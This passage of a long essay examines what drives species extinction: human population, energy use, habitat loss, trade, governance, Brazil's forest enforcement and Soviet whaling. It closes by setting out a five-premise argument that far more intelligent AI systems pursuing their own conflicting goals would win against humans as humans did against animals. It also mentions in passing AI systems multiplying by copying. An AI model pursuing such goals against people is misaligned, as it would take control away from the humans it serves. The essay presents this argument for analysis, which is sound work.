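with population on a logarithmic scale. A program estimated the baseline and γ from the dates of 351 extinctions. The team then used the resulting rates to simulate the whole period in steps of a century, starting with 6,065 species. Accuracy is 100% minus the average gap between the simulated and actual number of species, as a share of the 351. If the simulation had lost 100 species by some date and the real number was 86, the gap would be 14/351, or 4%.

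Temperature was a poor predictor by itself. Adding it to the population model did not make the model more accurate, and its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because the team tested the model on the same extinctions they had used to fit it. There are also no population figures from before 10,000 BCE, so Andermann and colleagues assumed that people reached each continent on roughly the date archaeologists give. They then assumed that the population grew at a rate Holdaway's moa study had estimated for the Māori, until it reached the continent's estimated population in 10,000 BCE. So for most of the 126,000 years, the "population" figures show little more than when people arrived. The temperature series is also limited because it comes from Antarctic ice and can't show a drought in Australia.

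Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reached the opposite conclusion for North America. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of how many people and animals were alive, and allowed for the uncertainty of each date. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, megafauna were scarcer when the climate was colder, but their numbers did not correlate with human numbers. The result was the same when species and regions were analysed separately.

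This is a fair objection to the idea that a population boom quickly killed everything. But in the hunting model, the number of hunters determines how fast the prey decline, not how many are left. Sixty hunters could wipe out the slow breeders described above over centuries without their own number changing, so hunter and prey numbers would show no correlation. The earliest people are also the hardest to find, as Surovell's simulation shows. The correlation with cold is evidence that climate mattered in North America, but the missing correlation with people is much weaker evidence that hunting didn't.

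### Population density today

Modern countries have censuses, so researchers don't have to guess their populations. In *Forecasting global biodiversity threats associated with human population growth*, Jeffrey McKee and colleagues compared nations using data from 2000 and found that human population density and the number of bird and mammal species together accounted for 88% of the variation in the density of threatened species.

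Much of that could come from dividing by area. If two countries each have 10 million people and 20 threatened species, but one covers 100,000 km² and the other 1,000,000 km², the smaller country has ten times as many people and ten times as many threatened species per square kilometre. The two densities rise together only because the countries differ in area.

Other factors also affect the link between population density and threatened species. People and wildlife both tend to do well in warm, fertile places, so a crowded country may have more species to lose. McKee's model accounts for the number of species, but not for how many of them live in only one small area. Mogelgaard (2013), in *Crowded Out*, notes that national income and farmland also predicted threats, though less strongly than density did, and that the model can't show why density matters. Farmland is a mediator if more people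 clear more land to feed themselves, and it is partly a confounder if good soil attracts people.

In 2013 McKee's team checked the model against figures from 2010. Ohio State University's *Outlook is Grim for Mammals and Birds as Human Population Grows* (2013) reports that the model's predictions held, and that the average country with a growing population is expected to have 10.8% more threatened species by 2050. Ten years is a short test, because most countries keep roughly the same rank in both population and threatened species over that time. Nine of the 12 countries whose populations shrank had slightly fewer threatened species, but if each country had an even chance of improving, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time. Most countries that lost population in that decade were also in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, where the collapse of Communist farming had already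 reduced the pressure on land. In *Human Population Density and Growth Validated as Extinction Threats*, McKee, Chambers and Guseman (2013) cautiously describe earlier research as supporting a strong correlation "if not direct causation".

Local surveys avoid some of these problems. *Landscape-level human disturbance results in loss and contraction of mammalian populations* compared 37 study areas in tropical forests and found fewer mammal species where more people lived in the surrounding landscape. The estimated effect was modest, and its uncertainty range came close to zero. Hunting could be part of the reason, since *Using the IUCN Red List to map threats to terrestrial vertebrates* found that hunting and trapping are the most widespread threat to mammals and birds.

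If population itself were the main cause, wildlife should recover where people leave. Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010, and Uchida, Matanle and Li (2025) looked for such a recovery in *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan*. They found that the number and abundance of species were more stable only where the human population was also stable, as quoted in The Week's *Is population decline good for nature?* (2025). They attribute this mainly to changes in land use, since land in places that lose people may still be built on, abandoned or farmed more intensively. Many Japanese species may depend on traditional farmland, so abandoning it can harm them. Fifteen years is also too short for a forest to grow back.

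As a population shrinks, each person may also consume more. Barrahmoune and Matanle (2026), in *Changes in Japan's food consumption footprints under human depopulation*, found that the total environmental footprint of Japan's food stayed stable between 2008 and 2022 while the population fell. That supports the argument in *Smaller human populations are neither a necessary nor sufficient condition* (2023) that population is blamed for losses that unequal consumption causes. The Overpopulation Project's *Conserving biodiversity means limiting human numbers* replies that people cannot protect nature without limiting their numbers. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the total footprint is the population multiplied by the average footprint per person.

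### Numbers and cognition

If cognition allowed the population to grow, population would be one of the mediators between cognition and extinction, not a competing explanation. People with better minds could raise h by inventing weapons and planning hunts, and raise P by finding more food.

We cannot say how much of the damage came from technique and how much from numbers, because the two multiply. Suppose a tribe grows from 50 hunters to 200 while h rises from 0.001 to 0.003. Growth in numbers alone would raise hP by 0.15, and better technique alone by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.55, and more than half of that increase happens only because both changed.

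Comparing modern humans with Neanderthals might separate the effect of intelligence from that of population size, but nobody knows how many Neanderthals there were. Andermann and colleagues found that the population of *Homo sapiens* predicted extinctions with 96% accuracy, and that accuracy fell to 90% when they used the population of the whole genus *Homo* instead. The drop could mean that earlier hominins did less harm per head. However, the team assumed that Europe and Asia already had as many hominins 126,000 years ago as they had people in 10,000 BCE. If Neanderthals were much sparser than that, as their small, scattered groups suggest, their low numbers could explain the drop.

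Populations can also grow without any change in cognition. The effect of hP is the same whether P rises because of farming, large litters of rats or, conceivably, the copying of an AI system. Since farming began, the human population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion without any increase in brain size.

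## Energy use, consumption and the loss of habitat

As the population grew, the average person also came to use far more energy. Foragers need little beyond food and firewood. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil (2017) estimates in *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* that they use no more than 5–7 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year. One gigajoule is about the energy in 30 litres of petrol.

| Society | Energy per person per year (GJ) |
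|---|---|
| Foragers | 5–7 |
| New Kingdom Egypt, around 1300 BCE | 10–12 |
| Early Roman Empire | about 18 |
| Europe, 1500–1800 | 17–22 |
| England and Wales, 1820 | 60 |
| England and Wales, 1910 | 153 |
| United States, around 2010 | above 300 |

Farming raised energy use per person only two- or threefold over thousands of years, but it raised population density far more. Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, estimates that most foraging societies had well under 0.1 people per km², while the earliest settled farmers in places such as Egypt had 100–200. Foragers using 6 GJ each per year, at a density of 0.1 people per km², would use 0.6 GJ per km². Egyptian farmers using 11 GJ each, at 100 people per km², would use 1,100 GJ per km², nearly two thousand times as much.

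Fossil fuels then raised both energy use per person and the number of people. Between 1850 and about 2020, average annual use per person rose from 22 to 75 GJ and the population grew from 1.25 to 7.8 billion, so total annual use rose about 21-fold. Population growth accounted for more of that increase than growth in use per person. People used about 22 trillion GJ in the seventy years after 1950, compared with about 14.6 trillion GJ from the end of the last ice age to 1950.

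These totals understate the change, because machines also became less wasteful. Smil calculates that the supply of fossil energy rose 14-fold during the twentieth century, while the heat, light and motion people got from energy rose more than 30-fold. In 1900 a farmer ploughing the Great Plains with six horses controlled about 5 kilowatts (kW) of power. A century later a farmer in a tractor, presumably no more intelligent, controlled more than 250 kW, equal to the steady muscle power of roughly 3,000–5,000 people.

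### How energy becomes extinction

Chainsaws and bulldozers clear in a day what would take a crew with axes weeks. Roads let farmers sell crops from deeper inside a forest, so it pays to clear land that used to be too remote. Nitrogen fertiliser, which takes a lot of natural gas to make, lets crops grow on poor soil. Some of it washes into the sea and feeds algal blooms that use up the oxygen, as the first forests may have done in the Devonian. Diesel engines and refrigeration let fishing fleets go further and deeper, and the share of the high seas they fished rose from about 1% in 1950 to 63% by 2006. Burning fossil fuels also warms the climate.

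The total weight of wild mammals and birds has fallen by nearly 80% over about the last 100,000 years. Hunters caused some of that loss long before anyone burned coal. Humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals.

Ecologists sort the direct causes of decline, which they call drivers, into five groups. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments, ranked them in this order: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation (such as hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.

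Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, made a more formal analysis of the evidence collected for that assessment. They screened 45,162 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two drivers, because counting studies would favour whichever driver scientists study most. Land and sea use again did the most damage, followed closely by exploitation, with pollution third. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second.

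This ranking is an average, and nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against it. The order also depends on the measure. Climate change ranked last as a cause of changes in species' populations but first as a cause of changes in which species live together.

The ranking also covers only recent decades. Blackburn and colleagues found that alien species were the most common listed cause of animal extinctions since 1500, but invasive species rank low in this ranking. Both results can be right, because many of those extinctions happened on islands, where introduced predators did great harm, while the ranking also includes declines that have not ended in extinction.

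Of the drivers of ecological destruction, climate change follows most directly from burning fossil fuels, but it has not been the main one on land so far. Most of the harm has come from what people did with the energy, such as clearing forest, and a bulldozer running on solar power would clear just as much.

### From lost habitat to lost species

To estimate how many species disappear when people clear land, ecologists use the species–area relation:

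S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, c is a constant for the region and the kind of organism, and z describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. A typical value of z is 0.25. Comparing the same place before and after clearing, c cancels out:

share of species left = (share of habitat left)^z

If people clear half of a forest, about 84% of its species remain in the long run (0.5^0.25 = 0.84) and 16% disappear. A species that disappears from the forest is extinct only if it lives nowhere else.

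Clearing a given area of forest eliminates more species when less of the forest is left. Clearing the first tenth of a forest eliminates 2.6% of its species, but reducing the forest from 20% of its original area to 10% eliminates another 11% of the original number. The second clearing does about four times as much harm with the same amount of fuel. So even with complete data on energy use, we couldn't work out how many species had died out without also knowing how much habitat was left.

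Habitat loss can take decades to eliminate a species, because a few animals can survive in a patch of forest too small to support their species permanently. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt.

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) that the method exaggerates extinctions. Its predictions are almost always much higher than the extinctions biologists observe. Supporters explain the gap by extinction debt, but He and Hubbell attribute it mostly to the method, because finding the first member of a species usually takes a much smaller area than removing the last one. In Scientific American's *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, Hubbell says the method assumes that a species is doomed if it loses any part of its population, however small. *Habitat loss does not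 play as great a role in extinction*, in Maclean's, puts the overestimate at up to 160%. An overestimate that large would reduce the 16% loss above to about 6%.

The species–area relation can overestimate extinctions partly because it doesn't account for the shape of the clearing. Suppose one bird lives only along the northern edge of a forest and another only along the southern edge. Ecologists often measure the relation in compact plots, and a compact plot covering half the forest would contain at most one of these birds. The relation therefore predicts that clearing half the forest will eliminate at least one of them. Clearing the northern half would eliminate the northern bird, but both birds would survive if farmers instead cleared an equally large band across the middle.

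Jacob Bock Axelsen and colleagues defended the method, and He and Hubbell replied in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*. He and Hubbell's objection is strongest for immediate losses. *Estimating species extinction rates* (He, Yang and Hubbell, 2012) describes the reversed relation as a way to estimate imminent extinctions. Birds confined to two thin strips of forest could still die out later, since a fire or a disease can wipe out a small population. He and Hubbell agree that habitat loss is the main threat to biodiversity, so the dispute is about how many species it eliminates and how soon.

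### Population, income and efficiency

To study why people clear land, researchers often use an equation known as IPAT:

impact = population × affluence × technology

Affluence usually means gross domestic product (GDP) per person, and technology means the impact per dollar of GDP. Written out, the equation is

I = P × (GDP / P) × (I / GDP)

P and GDP cancel, which leaves I = I. The equation is an identity, which is true whatever the causes are, so it cannot prove causation. It would be just as true with the number of guitars in place of GDP. If the number of guitars doubled while people cleared the same amount of forest, the impact per guitar would halve, but no forest would be saved. The equation is useful only if there are separate reasons to think its factors matter. It also treats them as independent, though a change in one can cause a change in another.

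Marques, Martins and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing impacts of land-use on biodiversity and carbon-sequestration*, used IPAT to study how farming and forestry affected birds between 2000 and 2011. They did not count extinctions. For each year they estimated how many bird species would eventually die out if land use stayed as it was. Their version of the species–area relation allows for the fact that some birds can live on farmland:

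share of species left = ((natural area + h × farmed area) / original area)^0.2

Here h is the value of farmland as habitat, derived from field surveys. If a plot of farmland has 30% fewer bird species than natural habitat, then h = 0.7^(1/0.2) = 0.17, so each square kilometre of farmland counts as 0.17 km² of natural habitat. A region that is half farmland would keep about 90% of its bird species, compared with 87% if farmland had no value as habitat.

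By this method, the number of bird species heading for extinction rose from 69 to 74, or 7%. With a broader estimate of how much forest people manage, the number rose from 118 to 121. The impact per dollar of GDP fell in every region, but population and economic growth outweighed the improvement.

World statistics give a rough idea of how much each factor contributed. Between 2000 and 2011, the population grew by about 15% and GDP per person by about 30%. With no change in the impact per dollar, the number of species would have risen from 69 to about 103 (69 × 1.15 × 1.30). The actual figure was 74, so the impact per dollar must have fallen by about 28%. In a logarithmic breakdown, whose parts add up to the total change, population growth added about 10 species, income growth about 19, and the lower impact per dollar removed about 24.

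A dollar spent on a haircut or software needs hardly any land. If people eat the same meals as before and spend their extra income on software, IPAT will show harm from affluence and a matching benefit from technology, even though farming hasn't changed. Krausmann and colleagues found that human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) per dollar fell during the twentieth century mostly because food and timber became a smaller part of the economy. The figures above therefore may not mean that income growth did twice as much harm as population growth, or that better technology offset most of the harm from both.

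Trade also makes the causes harder to see, because a country can reduce the damage on its own land by importing more beef. Marques and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the harm to birds from consumption in developed regions happened elsewhere. Consumption in Western Europe and North America did less harm in 2011 than in 2000, but most of the improvement came during the financial crisis, and the harm began to rise again after 2009. The German research centre iDiv (2019) reports that over 95% of the bird species endangered by farming and forestry were in Central and South America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Cattle farming accounted for about 28% of the total, more than any other activity.

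### When more energy spared nature

A new source of energy sometimes relieves pressure on an old one. In the 1720s British ironmakers used charcoal to produce about 20,000 tons of iron a year. According to Smil, this took at least 1,100 km² of woodland, cut and regrown in rotation. At that rate, a million tons a year would have needed about 55,000 km², roughly a quarter of Great Britain. Britain passed that output in the mid-1830s, but because ironmakers had switched to coke, a fuel made from coal, some of its forests began to grow back.

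Whales benefited only briefly when kerosene replaced whale oil in many lamps in the later nineteenth century. Engines then allowed whalers to catch species that had been too fast for sailing ships and rowing boats. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century.

Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) shows the same mixture of relief and new pressure. It nearly doubled between 1910 and 2005, while population grew almost fourfold and the economy more than 17-fold. HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes of carbon a year, even though energy use per person rose.

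Krausmann and colleagues give several reasons. Fossil fuels replaced firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen, whose feed had taken up 15–20% of farmland in Austria before 1950. Above all, yields improved. In 1910 the harvest from cropland equalled 41% of the plant growth that natural vegetation would have produced there, and by 2005 it equalled 69%. At the 1910 percentage, the 2005 harvest would have needed about 22 million km² of cropland instead of 13 million, a difference nearly the size of China.

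Ecologists call this effect land sparing. The calculation probably exaggerates it, because without fertiliser and tractors there would have been fewer people to feed. Roughly half the world's population now depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Higher yields can also make farming more profitable, which encourages farmers to clear more land. Intensive farming harms wildlife on and around the fields too, and Marques and colleagues say their estimates leave this out. Still, at any given population and diet, higher yields mean farmers need less land.

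The source of energy can matter as much as the amount. Krausmann and colleagues projected that HANPP would rise from 25% of potential plant growth in 2005 to only 27–29% by 2050 if past trends continued, but to 44% if people also took an extra 250 billion GJ of energy a year from crops and wood. This has already begun on a small scale. iDiv attributes part of the growth of oilseed farming in Asia and South America to the promotion of biofuels, which were intended to protect the climate.

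### Energy or intelligence as a predictor

If intelligence means cognition, energy use predicts ecological damage over the last two centuries better than intelligence does, because human cognition hardly changed in that time. Energy use multiplied while people cleared more land, fished more of the sea and warmed the climate. That correlation alone is little proof that energy use causes the damage, but we also know how people use engines, roads and fertiliser to turn wild land into farms.

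Energy use is a much worse predictor of earlier extinctions. About 1,500 people hunted New Zealand's moa to extinction. Even if each used 10 GJ a year, which is a high estimate, together they would have used 15,000 GJ a year, about as much as 50 Americans use now.

Energy use per person doesn't explain the differences between regions today either. HANPP per person is 5.8 tonnes of carbon a year in Latin America and 3.5 in Western industrial countries, which use far more energy per person. Latin America has lower yields, exports a lot of food and raises many cattle on land that used to be forest. In Asia, where farming is intensive and people eat less meat, the figure is 1.3.

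If intelligence instead means cumulative culture, it makes little sense to ask whether energy use predicts damage better than intelligence does, because energy use is a step between the two. People could not use coal to pump water or pull trains until they had learned to build steam engines. By one measure, the number of references that scientists cite, knowledge has grown by about 8% a year since the late 1940s, so its growth could match the rise in damage about as well as energy use does.

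But the same body of knowledge produced both the bulldozer and the high-yield crops that spared land from farming. Whether a farmer with a 250 kW tractor ploughs up the last of a prairie depends less on what the farmer knows than on wheat prices, subsidies and whether the law protects the land.

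## Institutions, knowledge and the slowing of some losses

If laws and prices matter this much, societies with similar tools should do very different amounts of damage, and damage should sometimes fall while capability rises. The dates of recorded extinctions suggest that some kinds of damage have fallen.

### A peak a century ago

Kristen Saban and John Wiens, then biologists at the University of Arizona, studied 912 plant and animal extinctions since 1500. The extinction rate rose steeply in the nineteenth century and peaked about a hundred years ago, as Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Wiens and Saban's *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) counts 102 extinct genera. The three worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the rate has fallen since. Energy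 use multiplied through the twentieth century, so if capability alone determined the extinction rate, that rate should have risen.

The fall in recorded species extinctions is less certain than headlines suggest. Climate Science's blog post *Extinction of Species* (2026) quotes statistics for the twelve decades from the 1900s to the 2010s. The decline was statistically significant in plants and arthropods (including insects, spiders and crustaceans). The trend was also downward in birds, mammals and all species combined, but too weak to rule out chance. The safer conclusion is that recorded extinctions have not accelerated.

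Part of the slowdown could come from delays in declaring species extinct. Biologists usually date an extinction by the last sighting, but the IUCN lists a species as extinct only when no reasonable doubt remains. Suppose ten species vanish every decade and the IUCN confirms each loss after 60 years. The Red List would then show ten losses per decade until the 1960s and none afterwards, although the extinction rate had not changed. The mulgaras that the IUCN declared extinct in 2026 had gone uncollected for at least 60 years.

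Wiens and Saban reply that the slowdown covers more than a century and remains when they leave out the 2010s. When they added 37 genera that are only possibly extinct, which disappeared fastest in the 1960s, the overall extinction rate still peaked in the decades around 1900. A delay in the records could therefore hide a recent rise, but it doesn't explain the early twentieth-century decline well.

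A larger gap is that the IUCN has assessed only about 163,000 of some two million known species. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, extrapolated from molluscs and estimated that 150,000–260,000 known species have died out since 1500. The Red List included 882 extinctions at the time of their study. They admit that the extrapolation is bold, but if it is even roughly right, the recorded trend covers less than 1% of the losses.

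The slowdown might also mean that the most vulnerable species have already died out. Nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, where invasive species were the main cause of extinction. Suppose rats reach an island with 40 kinds of ground-nesting bird and eliminate half of the remaining kinds every decade. The island loses 20 kinds in the first decade, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, even though the rats are just as deadly throughout.

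But islands still have many species at risk. According to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, 3% of the land vertebrates found only on islands have died out since 1500 and another 34% are threatened. For other land vertebrates, the figures are 0.3% and 19%. So depletion is probably only part of the explanation.

Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) points out that extinction also lags behind the damage that causes it, especially on continents, where habitat loss is the main threat. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions from invasive species and overhunting have declined over time, while those from habitat loss have increased. Habitat loss may also have built up a large extinction debt.

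### Conservation and enforcement

Wiens gives conservation some of the credit for the slowdown. The broadest test of whether conservation works is a 2024 analysis by Penny Langhammer and colleagues, which combined 665 trials from 186 studies. Each trial compared a conservation measure's results with what would have happened without it. The measures improved the state of nature or slowed its decline in 66% of cases, according to the University of Oxford's *Landmark study definitively shows that conservation actions are effective* (2024). In the Congo Basin, for example, deforestation was 74% lower in logging concessions with a management plan. Some measures backfired. In India, pulling out an invasive alga broke it into pieces, which then spread.

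The 66% is a share of trials, not of threatened nature, and a trial counts as a success even if it only slowed a population's decline. Researchers may also be more likely to evaluate well-run projects. *Reviewing the science on 50 years of conservation* objects that adding up results in this way treats conservation as apolitical, when the people who live with it often contest it bitterly.

Conservation has had a much smaller effect on all species together. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes calculations using the Red List Index, which falls as species move into categories of higher risk. For birds, the index fell by 0.49% between 1988 and 2008, and without conservation it would have fallen by 0.58%. For mammals, the figures were 0.80% and 0.94% between 1996 and 2008. Conservation therefore prevented about 15% of the decline in each group. That is a minimum, because the method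 doesn't count species that conservation kept from getting worse.

Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, found reports of conservation action for 52% of 67,217 animal species. Most of that action took the form of protected areas. The effectiveness of a protected area seems to depend on the government responsible for it.

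The best evidence for this comes from waterbirds, which volunteers around the world count every winter. In *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance* (2018), Amano, Székely and colleagues used nearly 2.5 million counts of 461 species at 25,769 sites to estimate how numbers changed between 1990 and 2013. They compared eight possible explanations, including economic growth, population growth, new farmland, climate change and the loss of surface water. The strongest predictor was governance, meaning how effectively a country's authorities exercise and enforce rules. Waterbirds increased in Europe but declined by 0.95% a year in South America, which adds up to 21% over 25 years.

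Protected areas were associated with rising numbers only in countries with more effective governance. In Iran, which has built dams and overused its water, even some protected wetlands have dried out.

Well-governed countries also tend to be rich, but the result held when the team controlled for income per person. It also held within species, as most species that showed a clear effect did worse in badly governed places. The result is still a correlation, and the starting date may make Europe's record look better than it is, because Europeans had drained many of their wetlands and shot many of their birds before 1990, so some populations were recovering from a low point.

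### Brazil's forest before, during and after enforcement

Brazil provides a better test, because one country has tightened, relaxed and again tightened the enforcement of its forest laws.

| Year to July | Amazon forest cleared (km²) | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | more than 27,000 | weak |
| 2012 | about 4,600 | strong |
| 2022 | about 11,500 | much reduced |
| 2025 | 5,796 | restored |
| 2026 | 3,335 | restored |

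Until 2005, clearing forest outside protected areas in Brazil was only a minor offence, and the government seldom enforced the rule that landowners keep 80% of their forest (Olken 2023, *Political Economy and Conservation*). The government then raised the fines and began to act on satellite images. *DETERing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2021) describes DETER, a system that scans the whole forest and sends inspectors the location of new clearings. The satellite could not see through cloud, which created a natural experiment. Where clouds hid more of the forest, inspectors issued fewer fines, and people cleared more land the following year.

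Prices for beef and soy also fell in the mid-2000s, so some of the decline in deforestation would have happened without the new policies. *Deforestation Slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon* (2012) tries to separate the effects of prices and policies, and estimates that the policies prevented about half of the clearing that would otherwise have occurred between 2005 and 2009.

Another way to allow for prices is to compare similar forest on either side of Brazil's border, under different governments. Burgess, Costa and Olken (2019), in *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune*, found that between 2001 and 2005 forest just inside Brazil disappeared more than three times as fast as forest just outside. In 2006, right after the reforms, the difference vanished. From 2014, during an economic crisis and as the government's commitment weakened, clearing on the Brazilian side of the border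 rose almost to its old rate. World prices affect both sides, so they cannot easily explain these changes.

Amazon deforestation rose by about 60% under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). Satellites still detected illegal clearing, but the government stopped imposing the required sanctions. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored them in 2023. According to The Brazilian Report's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon hits a record low* (2026), annual clearing by 2026 was 71% below its 2022 level and lower than in any year since records began in 1988. Meanwhile, Brazilian farmers set records for production and exports.

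Clearing in the Amazon does not seem to have simply moved to the Cerrado, the savanna to its south and east. Clearing there fell by 24% in the last year, according to *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (Neves, 2026). But these figures cover only outright clearing. Fire, logging and drought have degraded about 40% of the Amazon, and in recent years this damage has outpaced clearing.

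### Whales and the Soviet plan

Whaling shows how much damage a badly designed rule can do. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, at first set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or two and a half humpbacks. Fleets could fill the quota with any of these species, however rare, so the rule did little to protect those that most needed it.

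The Soviet Union ignored even these limits. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham (2014) reconstructed its catches from records that Soviet biologists had secretly kept. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 and failed to report nearly 179,000 of them. The country had little use for so many, and crews often stripped off the blubber and threw away the rest. But the state set catch targets, paid bonuses to crews that exceeded them, and raised the targets after a good year. Biologists on the ships warned that the whales were running out. When one biologist asked what future generations would think, the fisheries minister reportedly answered that grandchildren could not remove him from office.

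Markets can also make extinction profitable, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973. Suppose a company owns 100,000 whales worth $10,000 each and can catch 3,000 a year without reducing their number. That brings in $30 million a year. If it kills and sells them all, it has $1 billion, which earns $50 million a year at 5% interest. (This leaves out the cost of finding the last whales and the fall in price when so many are sold at once.) Extinction can therefore be more profitable when an animal breeds slowly, and an owner who plans carefully is more likely to notice this.

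The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Whalers killed around 80,000 whales a year in the early 1960s and now kill fewer than 2,000, although modern ships could find and catch them more easily. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimate that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s and have since recovered to around 25,000.

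The moratorium explains only part of the recovery. Southern humpbacks had been protected since 1963, international observers ended most illegal Soviet whaling in the 1970s, and many companies had already stopped whaling because whales were scarce and vegetable oil was cheap. Recovery has also been uneven. Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to a few hundred, and by 1998 had recovered to only about 1% of their original number.

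### Does damage fall as countries get richer?

Europe's waterbirds fit a popular idea called the environmental Kuznets curve. According to this idea, damage rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to want clean air and pay for it. Economists often test it with an equation such as

damage = a + by − cy²

where y is income per person. If b and c are both positive, damage peaks at y = b/2c. With income in thousands of dollars, b = 4 and c = 0.1, the peak comes at $20,000.

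Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found such a curve for sulphur dioxide in city air in 1991, and it fits several local pollutants fairly well but biodiversity much less well. Simon Dietz and Neil Adger (2003) compared tropical countries and found no such curve for species loss, although richer countries made more effort to conserve. Julianne Mills and Thomas Waite reanalysed the data in 2009 and also found little support for the curve.

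One reason is that extinction is permanent. Air clears soon after a factory installs filters, but when a country goes from losing five species a year to losing one, its total losses still grow. By the time a country is rich enough for its losses to slow, its most vulnerable species may be gone. Getting rich can also be harmful in itself. Amano and colleagues found that waterbirds declined more in rapidly growing economies.

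The curve also describes different countries at one moment, not one country over time. So even if Indonesia becomes as rich as Sweden, it may not treat its forests as Sweden does.

### Average test scores and forests

A few studies have tried to relate countries' environmental records directly to intelligence. Anastassia Obydenkova, Zafar Nazarov and Raufhon Salahodjaev (2016) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2010 and found less deforestation where estimated average IQ was higher, especially in weak democracies. In a second paper that year, Obydenkova and Salahodjaev reported that countries scoring ten IQ points above the world average were 23% more likely to sign international environmental agreements.

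Taken at face value, these results contradict the idea that intelligence causes destruction. But they depend on estimates of national IQ that go back to Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published scores for 185 countries in 2002. They had test data for only 81 of these and estimated the rest from the scores of neighbouring countries. Some of the samples were tiny and unrepresentative. The score of 59 for Equatorial Guinea came from 48 children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain.

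Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many with higher scores. They estimated the average for sub-Saharan Africa at about 80, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a test designed for schoolchildren in one country may not measure the same ability in another. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use Lynn's national IQ data.

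The studies also probably measure economic development more than cognition, a problem that better data would not solve. Test scores rise with schooling, nutrition and health, which are better in rich, well-governed countries, and these countries have other reasons to protect their forests. Many had also cleared most of their original forest centuries earlier, so they had little left to lose by 1990.

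### Damage moved abroad

Rich countries also cause more ecological damage than is visible within their borders because they import so much, as Marques and colleagues found for birds. Manfred Lenzen and colleagues (2012) linked threats on the Red List to the goods whose production causes them, such as coffee or timber, and traced those goods to their buyers. They attributed 30% of the threats, excluding invasive species, to international trade.

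Forests can seem to recover in the same way. Vietnam's forests grew back after the government restricted logging, but the country imported more wood. Patrick Meyfroidt and Eric Lambin (2009) calculated that the extra logging abroad equaled 39% of the regrowth between 1987 and 2006. Most of the gain was real, but counting only Vietnam's forests would overstate it by more than half. In 2025 Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove estimated that 24 developed countries had, on average, done 15 times as much harm to forest vertebrates abroad as at home.

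Moving environmental damage elsewhere weakens some of the favourable cases much more than others. Part of Europe's improvement, and of the downward side of the Kuznets curve, comes from buying beef, soy and timber from places with weaker rules. But Brazil is a food exporter and cut deforestation while producing more, so it didn't do this by importing what it used to grow. The whaling moratorium covers every ocean, so there is far less room to move the hunt elsewhere, although some of the palm oil that replaced whale oil came from cleared forest.

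### Knowledge and motives

All these recoveries depended on knowledge. Whoever killed the last moa probably didn't know how many were left. To limit a catch deliberately, people have to count animals they can't see, estimate how fast they breed and agree on how many to take, and no other predator is known to do this. A species with less cumulative culture could not have noticed the decline of whales across an ocean, let alone stopped it. On this reading, a destructive species can stop only by using the same abilities that made humans so destructive.

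Yet Soviet biologists knew what was happening to the whales, and Brazil's satellites recorded the fires and clearings that Bolsonaro's government left unpunished. The damage continued in both cases because the people in charge had other goals. Over periods this short, changes in rules explain changes in damage much better than changes in knowledge do.

Knowledge can also change what people want. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released recordings of humpback whales singing. The record sold widely and helped turn whaling from a technical question about quotas into a moral one, which made a complete ban politically possible. But many people heard the songs and went on whaling. The whales could not vote for a moratorium or enforce one, so their survival depended on enough powerful people coming to care about them or having some other reason to stop.

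## The argument from human dominance to AI

Many writers who warn about AI expect people to end up where the whales were, with no way to defend themselves against something more capable. They reason from what humans have done to other species. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans control what happens to other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
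3. Those systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own.
4. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
5. In such a conflict AI will win, as humans have won against other animals.

If all five claims are true, people will lose control of their future. Human history is directly relevant only to the claims about why humans dominate other species and who would win a conflict. The other claims are predictions about technology.

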